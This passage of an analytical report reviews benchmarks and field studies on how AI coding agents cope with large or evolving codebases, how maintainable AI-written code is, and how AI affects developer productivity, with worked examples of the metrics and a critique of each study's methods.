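The 10.3-fold fall in the study by Jin and colleagues is an average over 13 models, and the weaker ones account for much of its steepness. The table compares scores on the smallest and largest projects in the two benchmarks in which models rebuild Python software. Scores from Jin and colleagues are scaled so that an empty package gets 0% and the original gets 100%.

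| Benchmark | Model | Smallest projects | Largest projects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NL2Repo-Bench* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 51.8% | 25.1% | 2.1 |
| *NL2Repo-Bench* | GPT-5 | 38.4% | 9.6% | 4.0 |
| *NL2Repo-Bench* | GLM-4.6 | 34.4% | 6.5% | 5.3 |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.5% | 12.9% | 4.1 |
| Jin and colleagues | Average of 7 proprietary models | 44.9% | 6.2% | 7.2 |
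| Jin and colleagues | Average of 6 models with downloadable weights | 32.9% | 1.1% | 30 |

In both benchmarks, models with higher overall scores tend to keep a larger share of their performance as projects grow. The best models still lose at least as many percentage points, because they start from a higher level. GPT-5.6 Terra falls by 40 points and the downloadable models by 32. The share kept matters more for the scaling exponent b, which rises if agents save a smaller share of the effort on large systems than on small ones. If models kept more of their performance on large projects, those savings would be closer together.

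The absolute scores go out of date quickly. In *E2E-SWE*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 22.6 percent of the tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 51.9 percent and Opus 5 solved 67.7 percent. The translation results come from Opus 4.5, which is older than all three, so 15.3 percent is probably far below what current models would achieve on the large projects. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol on the database tool in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggests that OpenAI's models have also improved since these benchmarks. That comparison shows how fast scores are rising on a single program, but not whether the gap between small and large projects is closing.

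## What happens when agents keep extending the same code?

A small risk in each change adds up over a long series. If every change to a program independently has a 2 percent chance of breaking something, the chance that 50 changes in a row break nothing is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. Two percent is low compared with the 20 to 50 percent risk that Brooks estimated for repairs by human programmers.

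The result depends heavily on what happens after a mistake. If tests or a reviewer catch nine in ten breaks before release, the remaining risk is 0.2 percent per change and the chance of 50 clean changes rises to 90 percent. If each change instead makes the code a little harder to work on, so that the risk starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each change, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

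Tests that give the agent a fresh copy of the code for every task cannot detect such a rise, so in 2026 several research groups built benchmarks in which an agent has to build on its own earlier changes.

### Programs that grow in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent writes a program for the first checkpoint's specification, then extends its own code for each later one. It begins every checkpoint in a new session, with the existing code but no memory of earlier sessions. The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent must choose the internal structure. It never sees the tests.

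One of the problems is a tool for searching source code, which grows in five steps:

1. Find exact text or simple text patterns in Python files.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Find code by its structure, using placeholders that can stand for any expression.
4. Select code by further rules and correct it automatically.
5. Add support for Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program can pass the first checkpoint, but it has to rework much of its code at the second and fifth. If it hides the details of each language behind a common interface, as Parnas would have advised, adding a language takes little more than a new module. The first specification allows only Python, but it gives each search rule an optional list of languages, which suggests that others may follow. In one solution, a single function for finding matches had grown to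 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint and contained most of the program's branching.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Erosion is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complex. To calculate it, they first gave each function a complexity mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

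Suppose a program has three functions. The first has a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, so its mass is 4 × √16 = 16. The second has a complexity of 6 and 25 lines, for a mass of 30, and the third has a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, for a mass of 200. Only the third is above the threshold, so erosion is 200/246, or 81 percent. Splitting that function into several simple ones would reduce erosion to zero, even if the program still made all the same decisions.

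Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines

A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as storing a value under a name that the program uses only once. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once.

### How the agents' programs aged

None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8 percent of checkpoints. Each checkpoint includes the tests from earlier ones, so a fault that the agent never repairs makes every later checkpoint fail too. Counting only the new tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent of checkpoints. Nearly half of those checkpoints therefore failed at least one earlier test. On the core tests alone, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, it passed 66.8 percent of checkpoints.

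Erosion increased in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model wrote the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of creating one shared routine.

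For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Little-known hobby projects had an average erosion of 0.33, close to the 0.37 of the most popular projects, so the gap does not come from comparing agents only with popular software. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the human projects. That comparison is much rougher, because each agent step adds a whole set of features to a young program, while the human steps are points sampled from a repository's history. A fairer test would give human programmers the same 36 problems.

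The cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold between the first checkpoint and the last. Poor structure may explain little of this, since a larger program also gives the agent more to read. The cost of the next checkpoint correlated at 0.50 with the program's length but only 0.17 with its erosion. Erosion had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the pass rate at the next checkpoint. The experiment shows that agents' code gets worse by these measures, but not that the decay causes later failures. No run started a later checkpoint from well-built code, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by earlier choices from the difficulty of the new specification.

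### Large updates to real projects

A single large change is a different test from a long series of changes, although people often cite results on both as evidence of the same weakness. In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked agents to update mature Python projects from one release to the next. The 48 updates involved an average of about 610 lines in 21 files. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9 percent of them, compared with 72.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of single issues from real projects.

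Much of this drop could arise because each update combines several pieces of work and counts as solved only if every test passes. If a model solves 72.8 percent of single issues and the outcomes are independent, it would solve 28 percent of updates that combine four such issues and 20 percent of those that combine five. GPT-5.2's score lies between these figures, so the agents may have had no special trouble coordinating changes. The updates that no agent solved combined an average of 14.8 pull requests, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group.

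The scores also depend on the software that runs the model. GLM-4.7 had the highest score, 39.6 percent, in an agent program called SWE-agent, but solved only 4.2 percent of the tasks in another called OpenHands. There are only 48 tasks, so each is worth about two percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

### Repeated changes and regressions

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had agents update code in repeated rounds. In each of the 100 tasks, the agents start from an old version of a Python project and try to make it pass the tests of a later version. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent edits the code. A task runs for at most 20 rounds.

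Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a single regression. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so on more than half. Even a fairly low risk per round can produce such results. If each round had a 7 percent chance of a regression, only 23 percent of 20-round runs would be free of regressions.

The rules of the experiment probably made regressions more common than in normal use. The agent that edited the code was not allowed to run tests, which is how agents usually discover that they have broken something. Regressions also counted even if the agents repaired them in the next round. For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds, but this is only weak evidence that the agents' own changes made the work harder. The increase may also have occurred because agents dealt with the easy requirements first.

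*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared fresh starts with accumulated work more directly. It divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. Agents attempted every milestone starting from the developers' own code, and also worked through the milestones in sequence, building on their own earlier results. They scored above 80 percent with fresh starts, but the best score in sequence was 38.0 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2 to 21.1 percent.

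The agents continued to add new features at a nearly steady rate while broken tests piled up. The score combines two quantities to reflect this. Recall is the share of the milestone's new tests that the agent gets to pass, and precision compares these with the old tests it breaks:

precision = (new tests passed + 1) / (new tests passed + old tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

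An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,200 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 but breaks 18 old tests has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 18/36, or 50 percent. Its score is 67 percent, although 99.7 percent of the old tests still pass. If the agent doesn't fix the fault, the same failures can lower its score on later milestones.

The fall from 80 to 38 percent therefore partly reflects old faults being counted repeatedly. It fairly measures what users would experience if nobody repaired the software, but it exaggerates how much worse the agent becomes at programming. Some faults did obstruct later work, since buggy code often prevented later tests from running. The worst results came from agents that edited the same files repeatedly while running few tests.

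### Is the problem broken behaviour or poor structure?

An agent may struggle with its own earlier code because the code is wrong, or because it is correct but badly organised. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 series of three changes from 50 Python projects and had the agent make the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Both runs used the same model, task and tests, and each change began in a new session.

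Across five agent systems and two models, the success rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents started from their own code. When all the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. The table uses this stricter standard.

| State of the agent's own starting code | Later tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
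| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

In two-thirds of cases, the agent's code already failed an earlier test, and agents almost never repaired these faults. They had little reason to, because the tests were hidden and nobody told them anything was wrong. The faults also hurt later work. When agents started from code that failed earlier tests, they solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code, even when the old failures did not count against them. In one project, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting a file into lines and then reused it in the next task.

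When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, agents starting from it did about as well as agents starting from the developers' code. Excluding the few tasks that were already solved before the agent began or could not be checked, they did 2.7 points better from the agents' code (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). Agents were not noticeably more likely to fail the next task when the earlier changes were larger or were in different files from the ones the developers had edited.

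This is the best evidence so far on why agents do worse with their own code, and it suggests that uncorrected faults are the cause. But the projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and half of the developers' changes involved 17 lines or fewer. Structural problems might take far more than three small changes to have an effect. In Sturtevant's study of human maintenance, the tangled code that was costly to maintain spanned thousands of files.

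Agents do seem to build up such problems. On the *SWE-CI* tasks they solved, all 20 models wrote code that scored lower on a maintainability index than the developers' code. Fifteen followed surface conventions, such as naming and line-length rules, better than the developers did. The models also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers use the extra lines for structure that makes later changes easier, but they did not test this.

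Uncorrected faults and structural decay call for different remedies. If faults cause most of the damage, a project can prevent much of it by keeping a test for every earlier requirement and making the agent run them all before it finishes, though this works only for behaviour that the tests cover. Structural decay would need regular tidying, which an agent can skip and still pass the tests.

### Can agents keep their own code in order?

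The standard instructions in *SlopCodeBench* were only to implement the specification, so the agents' code may have been poorly structured because nobody had asked for anything better. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also tried a prompt that listed wasteful habits to avoid.

| Model | Erosion, standard prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Checkpoints passed, standard prompt | Checkpoints passed, quality prompt |
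|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the quality prompt, the agents started with cleaner code, but in most cases it then decayed about as fast as without it. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompt raised the cost per checkpoint by 11 to 25 percent. A second prompt, which made agents write a plan first, reduced erosion less, and all three models passed fewer checkpoints with it.

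The decay may have continued because general advice at the start of a task does not tell an agent when a particular function has become too complex. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), agents received a message after every turn in which they changed code. Some received only general advice about clean code. Others also received a list of the functions they had just changed whose complexity was above 6, with a request to simplify them.

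The lists almost eliminated erosion. On the *SlopCodeBench* problems, erosion in GPT-6 Luna's final programs was about 0.83 with no messages, 0.70 with general advice and less than 0.01 with the lists. For Claude Haiku 5.5, advice alone reduced erosion from about 0.43 to 0.05. Average erosion with the lists stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so agents can avoid this kind of decay if a tool keeps flagging it.

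Much of the improvement came from splitting functions, which lowers the erosion score without necessarily making the program simpler. Chapados and colleagues tested for this by merging functions used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the four models, only 8 to 18 percent of the reduction in erosion remained after the merging. These three models' programs did become somewhat simpler, as total branching fell by 14 to 21 percent. In 17 of 20 large reductions sampled, the model had split the code into pieces with a recognisable purpose.

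The tidier code did not pass more of the hidden tests. When agents received reports on both complexity and untested lines, their pass rate at the last checkpoint fell by 0 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model. None of these changes was statistically significant, though one analysis of all four models together suggested a small loss. Chapados and colleagues expect the benefits to appear in larger programs and longer series of changes. Evidence from human maintenance makes this plausible, but their experiment does not show it.

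Tidying also carries risks. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found that agents refactor code (reorganise it without changing its behaviour) during repairs less often than human developers do. The repairs that included refactoring were less likely to compile and no more likely to solve the problem. Agents also miss many flaws when refactoring is the whole task. In *SmellBench* (2026), researchers planted design flaws in code from real projects, and the best combination of agent and model, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 50.34 for removing them. The agents focused on flaws they could see locally and struggled with those that involved several files.

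### What human review and newer models might change

No person reviewed the agents' work between changes in any of these experiments. On a real project, a reviewer might reject a 240-line main function, and users would probably complain about a broken feature before the agent had built much on top of it. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that such complaints could be very valuable, because most of the loss occurred where the agent's code had faults that nobody had pointed out. The benchmarks measure how agents perform unattended, so they do not show how many hours of review would prevent the damage.

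In *SWE-CI*, newer models from the same company always scored higher than older ones, with the largest gains among models released in 2026. Progress in *SlopCodeBench* was less even. OpenAI's models rose from 9.7 percent of checkpoints with GPT-5.2 Codex to 14.8 percent with GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's fell from 9.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2 percent with Opus 4.7.

Later models do much better on at least one measure. Chapados and colleagues tested four models, including two released in August and September 2026, and describe pass rates on *SlopCodeBench* as close to the maximum. Their pass rate is the share of hidden tests that a program passes at the last checkpoint, whereas the 14.8 percent is the share of checkpoints where every test passed. The two figures can differ widely for the same program, because one failed test fails the whole checkpoint.

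The structure of the code has improved less clearly. When they received no messages about quality, the four newer models finished with average erosion of roughly 0.43 to 0.83, while the 15 earlier models averaged 0.49 to 0.76 over all their checkpoints. The comparison is rough because the newer models ran in a different agent program and their figures cover only final code, which tends to be more eroded than early code. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

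## Does AI-written code make real projects harder to maintain?

Open-source projects that adopt AI coding tools tend to become more complex within months, but much of the rise may come from having more code. The evidence that each line becomes harder to maintain is weaker and depends on statistical choices. Unlike in the agent benchmarks, people review and repair the code in these projects, so the results reflect people and tools working together.

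### Comparing adopters with similar projects

A simple before-and-after comparison would count growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of AI. Difference-in-differences corrects for this by subtracting the change in similar projects that did not adopt an AI tool. Suppose a project's complexity score rises from 1,000 to 1,500 after it adopts a tool, while a similar project without one goes from 1,000 to 1,200. The adopter's score rises by 300 points more, ending 25 percent above the 1,200 it would have reached at the other project's pace.

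The method assumes that both projects would have grown alike without the tool. Researchers can check whether they grew alike beforehand, but they can't rule out that something else changed when one adopted the tool. If a team installs an AI editor because it is about to build a lot of new features, researchers using this method will attribute all the extra work to the editor.

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied the method to 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors. For each adopter, they selected three control projects in the same programming language with similar recent activity, for a total of 1,380 different controls.

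The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, lines added nearly quadrupled and commits (recorded changes) rose by 55 percent. After the second month, neither was significantly higher than in the controls.

The changes in the code lasted longer. Warnings from static analysis, which scans code for likely faults and poor style without running it, rose by 30 percent on average. Cognitive complexity, which He and colleagues totalled over the whole codebase, rose by 42 percent. This measure resembles cyclomatic complexity but adds a penalty for branches inside other branches.

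A companion study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), examined 518 projects that had each received at least ten pull requests from autonomous agents. Most began using agents in mid-2025. The agents' effect on development speed depended on whether the project already showed signs of using an AI editor.

| Projects | Lines added per month | Warnings | Cognitive complexity |
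|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor adopters (He and colleagues) | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agents as the first visible AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Agents after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | −6% | +19% | +43% |

In the last row, only the rise in complexity is statistically significant. The 39 percent in the paper's summary is the midpoint between 35 and 43.

In the last group, complexity rose although output did not, so the rise is hard to explain by an increase in code. But complexity in these projects was already significantly elevated two months before an agent opened its first pull request. The AI editors they were already using, or some other change in the projects, could therefore account for part of the rise.

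### How much of the rise comes from more code

If complexity per line stays the same, a project with 30 percent more code has 30 percent more total complexity, whoever wrote it. To separate the effect of Cursor from the effect of codebase size, He and colleagues fitted a second model that follows each project from month to month and estimates how Cursor affects complexity at a given size. They also repeated their main comparison with two other versions of difference-in-differences.

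| Method | Warnings | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | +30% | +42% |
| Older standard version | +18% | +26% |
| Separate comparison for each month's adopters | −10% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |
| Month-to-month model at a given codebase size | −1% (not significant) | +9% |

At a given codebase size, warnings did not rise, but complexity rose by 9 percent. (The paper's discussion also mentions 25 percent, which does not match its table.) He and colleagues conclude that Cursor may not cause more warnings than people would by writing code at the same speed, but that it does make the code more complex.

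The difference between 42 and 9 percent is puzzling, because the main comparison also lists lines of code among its controls. In the second model, 1 percent more code goes with about 0.85 percent more warnings and complexity, which is plausible, so 9 percent is the better guess for the rise at a given code size, though a tentative one.

The third row of the table is a more serious problem because its 95 percent confidence interval for complexity, about −23 to +20 percent, excludes the main estimate of 42 percent. He and colleagues point out that many of the monthly groups are small and that this version adjusts for project characteristics only as they stood before adoption. Small groups make an estimate imprecise, but that alone does not easily explain a gap this wide. The finding that Cursor adds to complexity therefore depends partly on which method is right.

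*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examined the connections between parts of a program, which mattered more than length in the studies of human maintenance. It followed 74 Java projects that adopted AI agents and 77 similar projects for 13 months each. The researchers used a tool to count architectural smells, which are flaws in how parts depend on one another, in every monthly version. Most were cyclic dependencies, in which part A needs part B and B also needs A, directly or through other parts.

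The adopters' codebases grew by 12.8 percent relative to the controls, while the number of smells stayed about the same (+1.1 percent). Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7 percent, but this density can fall without any smells being removed. If a project with 300 smells grows from 50,000 to 56,400 lines and keeps all 300, its density falls from 6.0 to 5.3 per thousand lines. Larsen and Moghaddam rightly warn against reading the lower density as better architecture.

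The result is still mildly reassuring, because the new code could have added structural problems. But it is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the change in the number of smells runs from −8 to +11 percent. Smells may therefore have grown almost as fast as the code. The projects averaged about 45,000 lines, and those that dropped out because the analysis tool ran out of memory were mostly the largest. The study followed each project for only six months after adoption, which is too short for slow structural decay to show.

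Larsen and Moghaddam also compare the 30 percent rise in warnings reported by He and colleagues with a 28.6 percent rise in code, and infer that quality per line fell slightly. But the 28.6 percent is the rise in lines added each month. If a codebase of 100,000 lines would normally gain 2,000 lines a month, gaining 28.6 percent more would leave it only about 3 percent larger after six months than it would otherwise have been. Testing whether size explains the rise in warnings requires comparing that rise with the growth of the whole codebase.

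### Whether complexity slows later work

More complexity matters only if it makes later work harder. He and colleagues tested whether it does by estimating how a project's complexity in one month affects how many lines its developers add the next month. Their coefficient of −0.718 implies that doubling complexity, with codebase size unchanged, cuts the lines added by 39 percent. The paper reports 64.5 percent, which does not follow from the coefficient.

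By the same formula, a 42 percent rise in complexity would cut later output by 22 percent, and a 9 percent rise would cut it by 6 percent. The 6 percent figure is probably closer to the real effect, because the model holds project size constant and 9 percent is the estimated rise in complexity at a given size. Either loss is much too small to explain why the gain in speed disappeared after two months, since complexity would have had to more than quadruple to cancel that gain.

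He and colleagues suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects produced more code in months when developers were still changing their Cursor settings. This fits the suspicion, but developers may also be more likely to change their settings when they are busy anyway.

Lines added are also an imperfect measure of how hard code is to maintain. A team that spends a month simplifying its code may add very few lines, so the model would count that month as slow.

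### Extending code that someone else wrote with AI

A more direct test is to ask people to change the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, did this with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

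The second group took about as long with AI-assisted code as with the other code, and the quality of the results did not differ significantly, even though the AI users in the first phase included more Java beginners. The quality scores came from a tool made by CodeScene, Borg's employer, but the completion times did not depend on that tool.

The experiment could easily have missed a medium-sized effect. Borg and colleagues planned for at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one. Nearly half of all participants worked with interruptions, so many of the times are their own estimates.

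The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. The participants used assistants that completed code or answered questions, and probably understood most of what they submitted. Each solution had to pass the acceptance tests and was then changed only once, so the experiment could not detect problems that build up over many changes.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a similar test in which agents both wrote the code and later changed it. They took real repair and feature requests from four benchmarks, removed the bodies of the functions each request concerned, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed all the existing tests. An agent then attempted each original request twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's version.

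Agents did worse when they started from agent-written code than from human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7. In 454 cases, agents succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and in 64 percent of these they succeeded from the human-written code.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which agents' code that passed all the earlier tests was as good a starting point as the developers' code. A likely explanation is that two versions can pass the same tests and still differ. The clearest difference Patel and colleagues found in the code was in how functions handled errors and invalid input. For example, a human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value, and the next change may depend on that error.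 When the agent's code differed in this way, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high.

Some of the disadvantage may come from the tests for the second change, which the projects' developers wrote for programs built on the human code. The tests may therefore require a particular kind of error even if another would work just as well for users. Patel and colleagues used an AI judge to trace failures to their causes, and it linked only about a fifth of the failures directly to these differences.

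The complexity and length of the agents' first version did not predict which starting point would succeed. This is a reason for caution about the studies of Cursor and autonomous agents, because they track complexity and warnings, which largely miss the differences that caused problems for later agents.

### What happens to AI-written files afterwards

If AI-written files were hard to maintain, developers might have to repair them more often. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects over the same period. They followed each file for at least six months.

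| Later changes | Agents' files | People's files |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Bug fixes | 181 | 284 |
| New features | 336 | 256 |
| Changes made by people | 83% | 93% |

In the first month, agents' files received about half as many changes as people's files, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, agents' files received 9 percent fewer changes and 36 percent fewer bug fixes.

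The agents' files may have needed fewer fixes because the code was better, or developers may have neglected them. Sawada and colleagues suggest that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, or that some of the files are hardly used. Developers added features to the agents' files more often than to the human-written ones, which suggests they weren't avoiding the agents' files in general. But the agents' files may have been simpler to begin with. If developers give agents self-contained jobs and keep the central code for themselves, the agents' files would need fewer fixes even if agents and people wrote equally good code.

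To tell whether code gets few fixes because it is good or because it is neglected, a study would have to compare files with similar roles and use, and count the faults that users run into as well as the ones that get fixed. Sawada and colleagues did not match files by role and use.

The 83 percent figure probably overstates how much of the upkeep people did themselves. Sawada and colleagues identified agents by the account name on each change, so a change that an agent wrote under a developer's own name would count as human.

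Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked individual flaws rather than files. They ran static analysis on the code before and after 302,600 commits marked as made with an AI tool, across 6,299 projects. About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one detectable issue. Nearly 90 percent of the issues were code smells, such as unused variables or error handlers so broad that they hide failures.

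The AI commits also fixed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). For likely bugs and security weaknesses, they introduced more than they fixed, including about 1.5 security issues for every one fixed. This pattern is consistent with tools that are good at tidying code in one place but less reliable when a fault depends on the surrounding program. The most common likely bug was a reference to a name that the program never defines.

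Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21 percent for issues less than three months old and 23 percent for those more than nine months old. Most issues therefore seem to disappear within the first few months, and the rest tend to stay. The study has no matching sample of human commits, so it can't show whether people leave fewer issues behind.

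### Duplication and refactoring

Copied code makes maintenance harder because a developer who fixes a fault in one copy has to find the others. According to Patel and colleagues, the company GitClear has reported that duplication rose as AI assistants spread. GitClear sells tools for analysing developers' work, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The trend also has no control group, so the effect of AI can't be separated from that of other changes in those years.

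Comparisons with matched projects support GitClear's claim only weakly. Duplication rose by 7 percent among the Cursor adopters, but the rise was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change in either of their groups. But *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) later split the projects that had started with agents into two sets and found significant rises of about 15 and 14 percent. Both are well above the 8 percent for the undivided group, so the estimates seem sensitive to details of the method.

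Refactoring could remove such duplication, but agents may not restructure code enough to do so. Sawada and colleagues cite a study by Ottenhof and colleagues in which agents mostly made superficial changes, such as adding or editing annotations, while human developers made a wider range of structural improvements.

Large programs built mainly by AI also contain design flaws. In one experiment, researchers guided Cursor feature by feature through ten projects. The projects averaged about 17,000 lines and scored 91 percent for working correctly. One analysis tool found 1,305 design issues and another found 3,193, or about 8 and 19 per thousand lines. The most common included duplicated code, high complexity and oversized methods. Flaws like these raised costs in human-written systems, but the researchers had no human-written versions of the same projects to compare.

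### Whether written instructions help

Some teams keep instructions for AI agents in their codebase, such as using named constants or running the style checker before finishing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used these instruction files to divide the projects from the study of autonomous agents. The table covers projects in which agents were the first visible AI tool.

| After adopting agents | No instruction files | Instruction files |
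|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |

The projects with instructions added more code, yet their complexity rose about half as much, so something besides the amount of new code must affect how complex a project becomes.

It is much less certain that the instructions themselves made the difference. The projects that had them were more popular, with a median of 174 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub) compared with 55, and their teams may also have reviewed code more strictly or used better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues checked for the instruction files at the end of the study, so some teams may have written them after complexity had changed. The gap could also be due to chance. If the two complexity estimates are independent, a difference this large would arise nearly one time in five even if instructions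 had no effect.

Instructions take little effort to write, so they may be worth having even on this evidence, but they also need maintenance. In a separate sample of company projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams had never changed 74 percent of their AI configuration files after adding them. If the code has changed since, an agent that follows such a file may be working from an outdated description of the project.

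## Does AI speed up work on large, established software?

Somewhat more complex code may be worth accepting if developers finish their work sooner. In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down on large open-source projects they knew well. AI probably saves such developers time now, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Companies that adopt coding agents write a lot more code without clearly finishing more work.

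### A trial on developers' own projects

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, ran the early trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who completed 246 real tasks on projects they regularly contributed to. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code and were ten years old, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

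Earlier experiments mostly used small, self-contained exercises. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers were 56 percent faster with AI, but they were writing a very basic web server, and the model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

In METR's trial, each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the toss, AI could not make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. When they could use AI, most worked in the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took two hours on average, and the developers reported their own times, including time spent on reviewers' corrections.

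Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

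That mistake is a reason to discount surveys. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had changed the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the true effect is so large.

### Size or familiarity?

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help.
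- They knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- The AI did not use important knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down.

The evidence about project size is weak. Developers said that AI did worse in large and complex codebases, but the trial had only 16 developers, too few to compare projects of different sizes reliably. The evidence about familiarity is a little better because it comes from a comparison within the trial, where AI slowed developers down more on tasks they were more familiar with. This is probably because someone who already knows which lines to change can often edit them in the time it takes to explain the problem to a model.

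If size is the obstacle, AI will be a poor tool in any large codebase, whoever uses it. If the obstacle is the developers' familiarity with the code, AI could save a newcomer a lot of time in the same million lines, and it might be most useful on old systems whose original programmers have left, such as the US Treasury's COBOL programs. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains both on small new projects and in unfamiliar codebases. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to assign developers to familiar and unfamiliar projects of several sizes.

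Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 percent of their time, and waiting took 4 percent.

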